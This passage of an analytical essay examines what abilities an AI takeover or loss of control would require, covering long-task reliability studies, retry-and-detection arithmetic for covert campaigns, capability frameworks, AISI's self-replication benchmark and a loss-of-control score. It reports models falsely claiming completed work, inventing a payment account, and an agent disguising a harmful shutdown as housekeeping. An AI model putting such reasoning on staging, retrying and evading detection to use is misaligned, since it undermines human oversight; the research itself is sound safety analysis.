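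Running the same task repeatedly provides more information, because a mix of easy and hard tasks makes repeated runs tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the model either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao then compared the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. For five leading models in METR's older data, the result was evidence against a falling or constant hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also points out that the result may only show that human working time is a loose guide to how difficult a task is for an AI.

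If agents do become more reliable as they work through a task, an AI that got safely through the early stages of a takeover plan would become more dangerous with each stage. If instead tasks vary in difficulty, some month-long operations are feasible for the AI and others are almost impossible, and its chances of success depend on whether it can tell which are which.

### Errors that cause more errors

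Sinha and colleagues avoided mixing easy and hard tasks by making a single very easy task longer. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any error came from failing to carry out the instructions.

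All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so mistakes built up faster than they would have at a fixed error rate.

One possible cause was the growing length of the text the models had to read. Another was that models make more mistakes when that text contains their earlier ones, which Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". To separate the two, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. At turn 100, very large models were almost perfect when the record had no errors, but got steadily worse as the share of errors rose. Making models bigger therefore largely solved the problem of length,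 but not the effect of past mistakes.

Letting the models reason before they answered kept earlier errors from lowering their later accuracy. Qwen3 models trained to do this were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even seven numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy or better, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a single error makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

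The experiment used models from 2025, and current agents all reason before they act, but it still shows that assuming a constant hazard can be wrong in either direction. The assumption is too optimistic for a model that copies its own mistakes, and it can be too pessimistic for an agent that doesn't, which can follow a known procedure for a very long time. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real operation, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one of online shopping.

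### Running a shop

A small business is a harder test of coherence, because the right action today depends on what the agent did last week. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson designed it after the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman speculated that long-term coherence was what AI still lacked to do most remote work. Each part of the job is very simple, but the agents often got worse at it over long runs. A later version lasts a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark. In another version, several agents compete, each running one machine.

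*AutoVend* also gives a reason why running a shop differs from most tests. A seller's decisions keep affecting its stock and cash long afterwards. An agent that forgets an order it has placed may pay for the goods twice, leaving less money for everything else.

Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, had the same problem with real customers. Claude could write a polite message, quote a price and handle any single sale without difficulty. But it also made up a payment account and sold metal cubes at a loss, which shows that it misunderstood its own business. Every payment to the invented account would go astray until somebody noticed, however well Claude handled the rest of the transaction.

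This kind of mistake would be a greater risk in a secret operation. The shop's customers had good reason to point out that an account was fictitious, but an AI working in secret would have fewer people around to correct it.

### Trying again

An AI that usually fails could still succeed by trying many times. Copies of an agent can run in parallel, so a thousand attempts at a 160-hour operation need not take much longer than one. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62%.

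That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose instead that people notice one failed attempt in ten, and that noticing one ends the campaign. If attempts are made one after another, the chance of eventual success is p/(p + 0.1(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When p is about 0.1%, the chance of eventual success is only about 1%, because the campaign ends after about ten attempts on average.

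Detection protects much less against a slightly more reliable AI. If the 160-hour operation succeeds once in 30 attempts, as on the Weibull curve, the campaign has a 26% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds once in 8, as on the logistic curve, the chance is 59%. The uncertainty about METR's curves matters most when attempts can be detected, because without detection, a thousand attempts would make success practically certain on either curve.

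These figures are illustrations, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If long operations are like that, the 1 in 1,024 could mean that the AI can reliably carry out one operation in 1,024 and none of the others. A thousand attempts at the same operation would then be no better than one, and the 62% would apply only to an AI that tried a thousand different operations.

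Attempts can also affect one another. The AI might learn what to avoid from an attempt that nobody notices, if it keeps and uses a record of that attempt.

### Catching mistakes

People finish long projects because they notice and fix most of their errors, but the simple formulas treat every error as fatal. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon learned to fix half of the errors that now ruin its work. Under a constant hazard, its horizon would double to 32 hours, and its chance of completing the 160-hour operation would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32. If it fixed 90% of those errors, its horizon would be 160 hours and its chance would be 1 in 2.

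This kind of recovery already seems to explain much of the growth in METR's horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the increase mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But this ability is uneven, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* made little use of it.

Dividing the work into stages helps even if the agent itself doesn't improve. Suppose the same 160-hour operation is split into ten 16-hour stages, each stage succeeds half the time, and the agent repeats a failed stage before moving on. The agent would need about 20 stage attempts to finish, compared with about 1,000 attempts at the whole operation without stages. If people still notice one failure in ten and end the campaign, the agent's chance of finishing is 39% with stages and 1% without them.

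This only works if the operation can be divided into stages and the agent can tell when a stage has failed and undo the damage. METR tries to exclude tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces, because a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task. Its time horizons may therefore understate what an agent can do on jobs that divide neatly.

Notes and other memory aids carry the results of one stage to the next. They may also keep an agent's earlier mistakes from affecting its later work. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the record, models that did not reason stopped getting worse as they had before. An agent that starts each stage afresh with a short, accurate summary could benefit in the same way. But an agent that believes a fictitious bank account is real will pass that error on in its summary.

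A second agent could check the notes, but a copy of the same model is likely to have the same blind spots. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, taking a majority vote among several answers only slightly increased the length of the tasks that models could complete, and asking a model to verify its own answers did not fully solve the problem. Even a checker that finds the fault may not be enough, since the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to such criticism with caveats.

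Checks are more dependable when they come from outside the model. A program either runs or crashes, and a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. An agent breaking into a computer network gets this kind of feedback at almost every step, and can correct itself many times before it needs human help. It gets much less feedback when it has to judge whether an accomplice is loyal or whether its overseers have become suspicious, and it may learn the answer only after the plan has failed.

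## Which abilities a takeover would need

A gap in an AI's abilities protects people only if a takeover requires the missing ability. A *capability bundle* is a set of abilities that would together be enough for a takeover. Bostrom's six superpowers form the most demanding bundle, because each requires outdoing the rest of civilisation at something. Most later proposals require less, and they differ in which weaknesses an AI could have and still take over.

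### Human-level ability in very many copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems would not need any superpowers to take over. He sets aside why they would turn on people and asks what would happen if a great many did so together. He assumes that each AI can do roughly what a person could do working remotely from a computer, and argues that they would win because there would be so many of them.

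The numbers come from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power that trained the model could then run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each, a workforce 5–10% the size of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adapted these inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which such AI arrives around 2036. The result depends only on the ratio between the two costs. If a copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be about 32 million copies, still more than ten times the personnel of the US armed forces.

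The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to fit more copies onto it. People could still switch off the machines, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps property that human allies held for them. He also considers a world that runs very few human-level AIs, which the researcher Carl Shulman compared to dry tinder waiting for a spark. A single AI that got free could multiply quickly, because so much computing power would be available to rent.

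Karnofsky's bundle requires no body and no skill beyond that of a well-paid professional. It allows individual copies to be somewhat unreliable, because other copies can repeat work that fails, but it does not allow weaknesses that all the copies share. A group of a hundred million people will include some who are good at almost any task, but the same number of copies of one model might all be unable to tell whether an ally is loyal, and adding more copies would not help. Karnofsky's AIs therefore need lower peak abilities than Bostrom's, but their weakest abilities still need to be strong. The agents that completed a fifth of the office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* were well short of that standard.

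The copies would also have to work together without being caught. Karnofsky says little about how, except that AIs could open email accounts and write to one another.

### Planning, awareness and a reason to try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered motive as well as ability in his 2022 report on power-seeking AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses the report, among other works, to explain why a system might seek control without any hostility to people. Carlsmith focused on systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means understanding what could be achieved by gaining power over people, and how to gain it.

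The word "some" allows a lot of unevenness. A system could qualify through hacking and research while being very bad at running a shop. It would still need both planning and strategic awareness, because an AI that lacked either could have great ability without ever directing it at a takeover.

A fuller version of the framework has three groups of prerequisites. The first group, the *agential* prerequisites, concerns the AI as a planner:

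- it can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out;
- planning really does determine its behaviour in the case at hand;
- the plans it considers include taking over;
- its later behaviour is consistent enough to complete the plan it chose.

Current agents seem weakest on the last point. For example, one of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested cut short the exploration it had planned. People also fail to follow through on plans, but a takeover plan might have to last for years.

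The *goal-content* prerequisites concern what the AI wants. It must care about some outcome in the world, and care about it far enough into the future for a takeover to be useful. For example, a takeover that takes months would not help an AI that only wants to finish a report by noon.

The third group concerns *incentives*. Even an AI that could plan a takeover, and would gain something from one, might have a better option. Its choice depends on how good its best alternative is, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to the steps along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Suppose S is the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best alternative. If S is greater than B and B is greater than F, an AI that maximises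 expected value will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success, p, satisfies

p > (B − F) / (S − F).

An AI that values a failed takeover at 0, a successful one at 100 and its peaceful alternative at 90 has reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the peaceful alternative is worth only 20, a chance above 20% is enough. One peaceful alternative might be to earn money legally and spend it on whatever the AI wants.

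This calculation mattered little in the classic scenario, because a superintelligence was almost certain to succeed. It matters more for an uneven AI, because p is lower. An uneven AI also has fewer routes to power. A superintelligence trained never to lie might find a way to take over that did not count as lying by its own definition. An AI that could take over only by hacking would have no such alternative, so a strong aversion to hacking could be enough to stop it. Fairly crude training against obvious misbehaviour might therefore work on an uneven AI even if it would fail on Bostrom's superintelligence. All of this assumes that the AI judges its chances roughly correctly.

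### Losing control to a less capable AI

Evaluators need to know what to test for, so they tend to work from lists of separate abilities. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to spread copies of itself beyond its developers' control.

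Bostrom's table has no separate row for deception, situational awareness or self-proliferation. All three are particularly useful to a system too weak to win openly. But the nine abilities are things to look for, and a takeover would not necessarily require all of them.

In an October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki consider what would turn an ability into influence over events. They use five dimensions for an AI acting on its own.

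| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do, including how its abilities work together |
| Autonomy | How far it can choose and carry out actions without human approval |
| Access | The tools, networks and people through which it can affect the world |
| Persistence | How long its activity continues, and what carries over from earlier work |
| Strategic competence | Whether it can anticipate opposition and adapt when a plan fails |

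Access often depends on what people have connected the system to, so it is not an ability of the AI. The same model could be harmless in a sealed test environment and dangerous in a bank's payment system. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the freedom people give a system from how reliably it uses that freedom. A company can give broad permissions to an agent that performs badly on long tasks. For autonomy, they cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, which considers planning, tool use and task length together.

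They write an AI's potential to cause large effects on its own as

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S),

where the letters stand for the five dimensions in the order of the table, with X for access. They deliberately leave the function g unspecified. None of the five has to be high in every case. One action can do lasting damage without any persistence, and an error can be disastrous even if the system has no strategy.

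Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that people can lose control without AI surpassing them in every domain. A more limited system could be enough if it is very widely used or makes important decisions. Suppose most hospitals in a country let the same model order their medicines. If the model misapplied a new regulation, all of those hospitals could run short of medicines in the same week, and some might no longer have staff who could take over the ordering. This could happen even if the model did not want power and could not hide a plan.

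The example is also a long way from a takeover, because the hospitals could hire new staff. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction, saying that their argument does not demonstrate that current or moderately capable systems could cause a permanent catastrophe. Anyone claiming that would have to explain how the harm would spread, why safeguards would fail and why people could never recover. One possible route is that people gradually delegate more decisions until they can no longer take them back. The framework is a guide to what to investigate, but it contains no measurements of how likely any of these routes is.

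### The minimum viable takeover AI

The *minimum viable takeover AI* is the least capable system that would have a real chance of taking over. The concept is useful because the first dangerous system could differ from the most dangerous one imaginable. AI abilities improve at different speeds, so the first dangerous system would probably be much better than necessary at some things and only just good enough at others. Like current language models, it might be below human level at many tasks and superhuman at others, and it might still make some of their characteristic mistakes.

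A system like this could be vulnerable to precautions that a superintelligence would foresee and get around. But it would be unsafe to rely on the system being barely competent at a particular task, such as recruiting people, because it might be far better at that task than a takeover requires.

People who accept the concept disagree about how flawed such a system could be. Some expect any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to think and behave quite rationally, even if less capable and more reckless systems come first. Others reply that an AI could understand the world very well and still be confused about its own values or what its future versions will want, because training may never have rewarded clear thinking about those subjects. Nobody can test either view yet, because no such AI exists. How flawed the system is also affects whether it would wait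 for a better opportunity.

The minimum abilities needed for a takeover also depend on what people let AI systems do and how well they secure their own systems. If companies put agents in charge of more servers, factories and weapons, a weaker AI would have a chance of taking over, while restricting access and repairing security flaws would raise the minimum. A model could therefore meet the minimum without improving, because people let it do more.

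### Replication as a smaller bundle

An AI could escape human control with fewer abilities than it would need to take over. AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether AI agents have the skills to copy themselves across the internet and keep the copies running. To design it, AISI's researchers started from successful replication, asked what it would require, and kept dividing the answers until they had tasks they could test. They identified four main abilities:

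- getting hold of the model's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- installing and running the model on other machines;
- obtaining money or computing power for the copies;
- keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control.

The list does not include inventing weapons, persuading the public or outplanning governments. A system with the four abilities on the list could cause loss of control without being able to take over. AISI thinks the consequences could range from a minor nuisance, like an especially malicious spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

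The benchmark has 20 groups of tasks. In the first results, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of them, and on 9 when tested on the hardest versions. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model with a 6.7% chance of success on each one would score about 50%, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. A model can therefore score above 50% and still fail more than nine tries in ten.

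Models handled cryptocurrency payments and computing providers' websites well. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial services use, so they would probably have needed human help to get a bank account. Some failures reflected behaviour more than ability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, gave up early, or refused to continue when they noticed that the environment was simulated. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the benchmark, concluded that the models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

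AISI reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% on the same 11 by summer 2025. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The tests also simplify the real actions.

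Failing the tests is more informative than passing them. If AISI's list of component tasks is right, a model that cannot do them probably cannot replicate. But AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not mean a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

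These results describe models from 2025 and are probably out of date. AISI's report also said that AI still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but Claude Mythos Preview has since completed one with 32 steps. In 2026, METR studied the risk of *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents run without permission. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR as expecting that such deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

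Replication could be the first step of a takeover, as in Karnofsky's scenario of a single AI that gets free and multiplies. But copying alone doesn't give an AI new skills. To go further, the copies would need the other abilities he describes, unless they could survive long enough to acquire better models.

### Power that intelligence does not supply

Several sceptics doubt that abilities like these would give an AI enough power. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that humans dominate other species mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, and much less because individuals are clever. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from another continent. A person twice as clever as everyone else would not have technology twice as good, and could only buy more of what everyone else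 had made.

So we should not expect an AI somewhat better than the best scientist to match the output of a whole society. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed about a hundred thousand people and took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

Power also depends on what other people allow. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help, and an AI may have none of them. If it does valuable work, its owner collects the payment. Employers have a reason to avoid a system whose aims they cannot check, even if it is very good at the job. Grace adds that an AI would compete with people who have their own AI tools. She also points out that intelligence brings people only modest rewards. By one rough estimate, someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone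 of average intelligence.

Grace acknowledges that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, and she doesn't rule out that many AIs together could outdo a large number of people. Her argument is strong against the idea of one slightly superhuman AI quickly taking over alone, but weaker against Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of AIs. They disagree mainly about what people will hand over to AI systems. Karnofsky expects companies to give them a role throughout the economy because it is profitable, while Grace thinks companies may hold back in jobs where trust matters.

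Other critics question specific achievements that takeover stories take for granted, such as fast research. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching acceleration in science or the economy. Progress may depend more on data, instruments and institutions than on the number of researchers, in which case millions of AI scientists would achieve less than Karnofsky expects. The program AlphaZero mastered the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a chemist has to wait for experiments to finish.

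A new weapon takes even longer to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to full-scale production. An AI would have to acquire raw materials, precision machinery and unwritten practical know-how, and run repeated tests, all without attracting attention.

The same critics doubt that an AI could command people's loyalty. Leaders such as Napoleon relied on personal presence and a record of success, and text or video may be a poor substitute for presence. Bribes and threats are less dependable than loyalty, and a government can freeze the money that pays for them. An AI that worked through a human figurehead would need that person to keep cooperating.

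Defenders of the takeover scenarios reply that intelligence can replace some experimentation, much as an expert can finish a video game far faster than a good player under the same rules. An AI could also choose among many possible technologies and would need only one that it could develop quickly. On loyalty, defenders point to the many advisers in history who ruled through a monarch. They add that an AI would have learned about people from the internet and from conversations with millions of users.

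More recent experiments support each side on different points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can persuade people through text, but their results don't show that it could win loyal accomplices. The rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues support the doubts about AI's ability to do research. Neither experiment shows how much a very intelligent system could shorten the time needed to build and test a weapon.

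### Skills that nobody can practise

Another objection is that AI systems become good at the tasks developers use them for, because developers find and fix faults in those tasks. An agent that manages a paper-clip factory gets plenty of practice at buying wire and none at geopolitics, so its success in the factory is little evidence of how it would handle a hostile government.

Sceptics who make this argument consider it nearly impossible to subjugate humanity, because doing so would take almost faultless performance, far above human level, in many fields. They think a system could reach that standard only through an enormous amount of trial and error, and there is no dataset of successful worldwide conspiracies to train it on. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which took much longer to develop than expected, partly because the software kept encountering rare events it had little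 experience of. A takeover would involve many more such events than a game of Go.

The main reply is that a capable system would learn the abilities it lacked. Educated people can often learn a new field from books without training, and a sufficiently general AI should be able to do the same. It could also plan around its weaknesses. An AI with a robot body that could not do a backflip would leave backflips out of its plan, or persuade people to teach it by giving an innocent-sounding reason. A patient system might spend years accumulating money and influence and never attempt anything it expected to get wrong.

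The sceptics answer that some of the difficult steps are unavoidable. Any takeover involves many unpredictable people, and an AI cannot learn from a book how a particular general will react to a particular lie. General intelligence also does not make every skill equally easy to learn, and many brilliant people struggle to manage others. An AI that takes years to prepare may face rival AIs by the time it is ready.

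Both forms of the reply assume that the AI knows its own limits, which the agents in the research and office tests often did not. A system with this weakness could easily plan a step that it can't carry out. The reply is much more convincing for a future system that can learn on the job and assess itself accurately.

The sceptics' standard may still be too high. An AI would need to be almost faultless only if most mistakes would end its takeover attempt, and human armies win wars despite serious mistakes. How much competence a takeover requires depends partly on how many of the AI's mistakes people would notice and act on, and on whether its strengths could make up for its weaknesses.

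### The proposals compared

The proposals differ more on which weaknesses would stop an AI than on which strengths it would need. The table includes replication for comparison, although replication would amount only to loss of control, not a takeover.

| Proposal | What it requires | Weaknesses it allows | Weaknesses that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superpowers | Overwhelming skill at six strategic tasks, or at one that leads to the rest | Early gaps that the AI can close by improving itself | Being unable to improve itself without human help |
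| Karnofsky's population of AIs (Cold Takes) | The abilities of a remote worker, in hundreds of millions of copies that cooperate | No superhuman skills, no body, some unreliable copies | A serious gap that every copy shares |
| Carlsmith's prerequisites | Some abilities that bring power, planning, strategic awareness, suitable goals and incentives | Incompetence at anything the plan does not use | Abandoning plans halfway; a good enough peaceful alternative |
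| Dangerous capabilities of Shevlane and colleagues | A list of nine abilities to test for, with no fixed combination | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |
| Five dimensions of Sienicki and Sienicki | Some mix of capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence | Below-human ability in many domains | Little access, or safeguards that work |
| Minimum viable takeover AI | Just enough of whatever a takeover needs in the circumstances | Many abilities below human level, and recognisable mistakes | A gap in something the available plans all need |
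| Self-sustaining replication (AISI) | Obtaining weights and resources, running copies, keeping them running | No skill at weapons research, politics or mass persuasion | Failing at any of the four stages without human help |
| Grace's sceptical view | Access to money, allies, rights and trust as well as intelligence | Depends on how much access people grant | Being shut out of positions of influence |
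| Near-faultless performance, the most sceptical view | Far more than human skill in many fields, including some with no training data | Almost none | A serious error at a step the AI could not practise |

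## Whether one weak ability blocks the rest

An AI that is excellent at hacking but cannot win anyone's trust will fail if its plan needs both skills, and may succeed if either is enough. A requirement is *conjunctive* if an AI needs every listed ability to meet it, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a conjunctive disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its most likely condition.

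Suppose three abilities matter for a takeover, say hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and an AI has an independent chance of being good enough at each during an attempt. An even AI has a chance of 0.5 for each ability. A jagged AI has chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which have the same average. If the AI needs all three abilities, the even AI succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the jagged one with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. If one ability is enough, the AI fails only when all three are inadequate, so the even AI succeeds with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875 and the jagged one with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.955.

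This arithmetic doesn't estimate the risk from any real system, but the direction of the effect is the same for any probabilities with a fixed average, because a product is largest when its factors are equal. Jaggedness lowers the chance of success when the system needs every ability and raises it when any one is enough.

Real requirements may be partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone. With a mixed requirement like this, whether one strong ability is enough depends on which ability it is.

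| What a takeover needs | Even AI (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Jagged AI (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Any one of them | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| The jagged AI's best ability alone, or the other two together | 0.625 | 0.905 |
| The jagged AI's worst ability alone, or the other two together | 0.625 | 0.505 |

The comparison also depends on keeping the average fixed, which developers have no reason to do. If an update raises the even AI's hacking from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves its other abilities unchanged, the AI becomes both more jagged and more dangerous. Its chance of success rises to 0.225 if it needs every ability and to 0.975 if it needs only one.

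### Does jaggedness lower the risk?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, once listed developments that would change his "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to extinction, an irrecoverable collapse or the loss of human control over the future. He thought that more jagged abilities would lower it and less jagged ones would raise it. He also thought the risk would be higher if AI's relative strengths shifted toward coding and AI research.

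One reader replied that jaggedness might bring the danger forward, because an AI would need only one superhuman ability that was enough to win, such as persuasion or hacking. Another thought neither position was justified, because nobody knows which abilities an AI would need or has a way of classifying abilities that matches real-world risk. If more combinations of abilities would be enough than people expect, low scores on supposedly essential abilities will give false comfort. If an AI needs more abilities at once than people expect, jaggedness protects people, perhaps through a weakness in something essential that nobody has thought to measure.

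This last reply is right about the state of knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts do not agree on which combination of abilities loss of control would require, or at what level. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities are necessary, which smaller skills make them up, or how good an AI would have to be at each. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI must be able to copy itself to spread and adapt on its own. Mowshowitz may still be right, but his view depends on most of the requirements being needed together, and nobody has established that they are.

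In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, lists the conditions for a fast catastrophe. A superintelligent AI must exist. It must already have the critical knowledge or be able to acquire it within a couple of weeks at most. It must quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous, the control and knowledge together must make it competent to cause a catastrophe, and it must misuse that competence at once. All of these conditions must hold, but the AI can meet the knowledge condition in either of two ways, so one that is hopeless at research could still meet it if someone else has already made the discovery.

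Luuk also divides an agent's competence into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Here I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions that the agent's tools, permissions and physical access allow. If C is zero, all three terms are zero, and no amount of intelligence or knowledge helps. If I is zero, the last two terms remain, because an agent can follow a known recipe without much intelligence, or do damage because someone put it in charge of something dangerous.

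To see how far a bottleneck limits a strength, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses, but each test takes the same time for every agent. An agent nine times as likely as its rival to pick deliberately rather than at random finished up to 8.9 times as fast. In a digital setting, its advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when some steps needed slow authorisation. The simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten or bypass a test, so it can't show whether that is true. The conditions in Luuk's chain are jointly sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but each one may not be necessary. Preventing one of them blocks this route to catastrophe, but slower routes may remain.

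Sotala (2018) made an earlier case for a disjunctive view in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. Sotala asks readers to imagine an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world, much like the minimum viable takeover AI. Such an AI would be dangerous despite its gaps, so Sotala rejects the common objection that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. An AI would have to excel only in the dimensions that matter. The "crucial capabilities" Sotala discusses are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter behind the essay, holds that such abilities could appear at any point between today's narrow AI and superintelligence.

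Sotala chose these three because each could do major damage, and damage is easier to bring about than lasting control. Jones (2026) gives an economic reason for this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In many kinds of production, the weakest step, or "weak link", limits the output of the whole process. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because a company gains little from automating nine steps if the tenth still limits output, but they may speed up the harm, because an attacker has to break only one link. Jones's example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

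The two sides of the argument may therefore be describing different events. One outstanding ability aimed at one weak point could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A takeover seems more likely to require several abilities, because an AI that had crashed the banks would still have to survive the response, run or replace the machinery it depends on, and permanently keep people from regaining control. This judgement rests on the structure of the scenarios, and no experiment supports it.

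The level of ability an AI needs also depends on the defenders. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare. Sienicki and Sienicki express the general point by subtracting society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt AI from the AI's capabilities.

### A score that multiplies

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turned the conjunctive view into a measurement. They started from theories in psychology and criminology in which harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act and weak control, all at once. Their loss-of-control score is

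LoC = M × C × E

where M is misaligned motive, C is harm-enabling capability and E is the ability to evade monitoring. Each factor runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of several aspects. Motive includes power-seeking and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Evasion includes deception and sabotage. The researchers measured 13 aspects with 29 tasks.

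They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and found scores between 0.06 and 0.17. These look low partly because multiplying fractions produces small numbers. A model that scored 0.55 on every factor would score 0.17 overall. The score isn't a probability, so 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control.

To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues built 400 simulated cases, with 20 variants of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent on a shared computer that is running out of memory can shut down another program and pass this off as routine housekeeping. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful act and a monitor, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, didn't notice. The correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 across the 260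 pairs of one model with one scenario.

The 0.84 correlation is based on only 13 models, so its standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even this range is calculated as if the models were unrelated, although five of them are Qwen models. The correlation of 0.57 means that the score accounts for about a third of the variation between pairs.

A bigger problem is that the predictor and the outcome overlap. Each scenario combines one aspect of motive, one of capability and one of evasion, and the score for that scenario uses the same three aspects. A failure also required the agent to do the harm without getting caught. It would be surprising if the scores and the failures were unrelated. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the product of the three factors with their sum. Models that almost entirely lacked one factor would provide a sharper test, because multiplication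 predicts hardly any failures for them and addition might predict many. None of the 13 models had a product of zero, so none scored zero on any factor.

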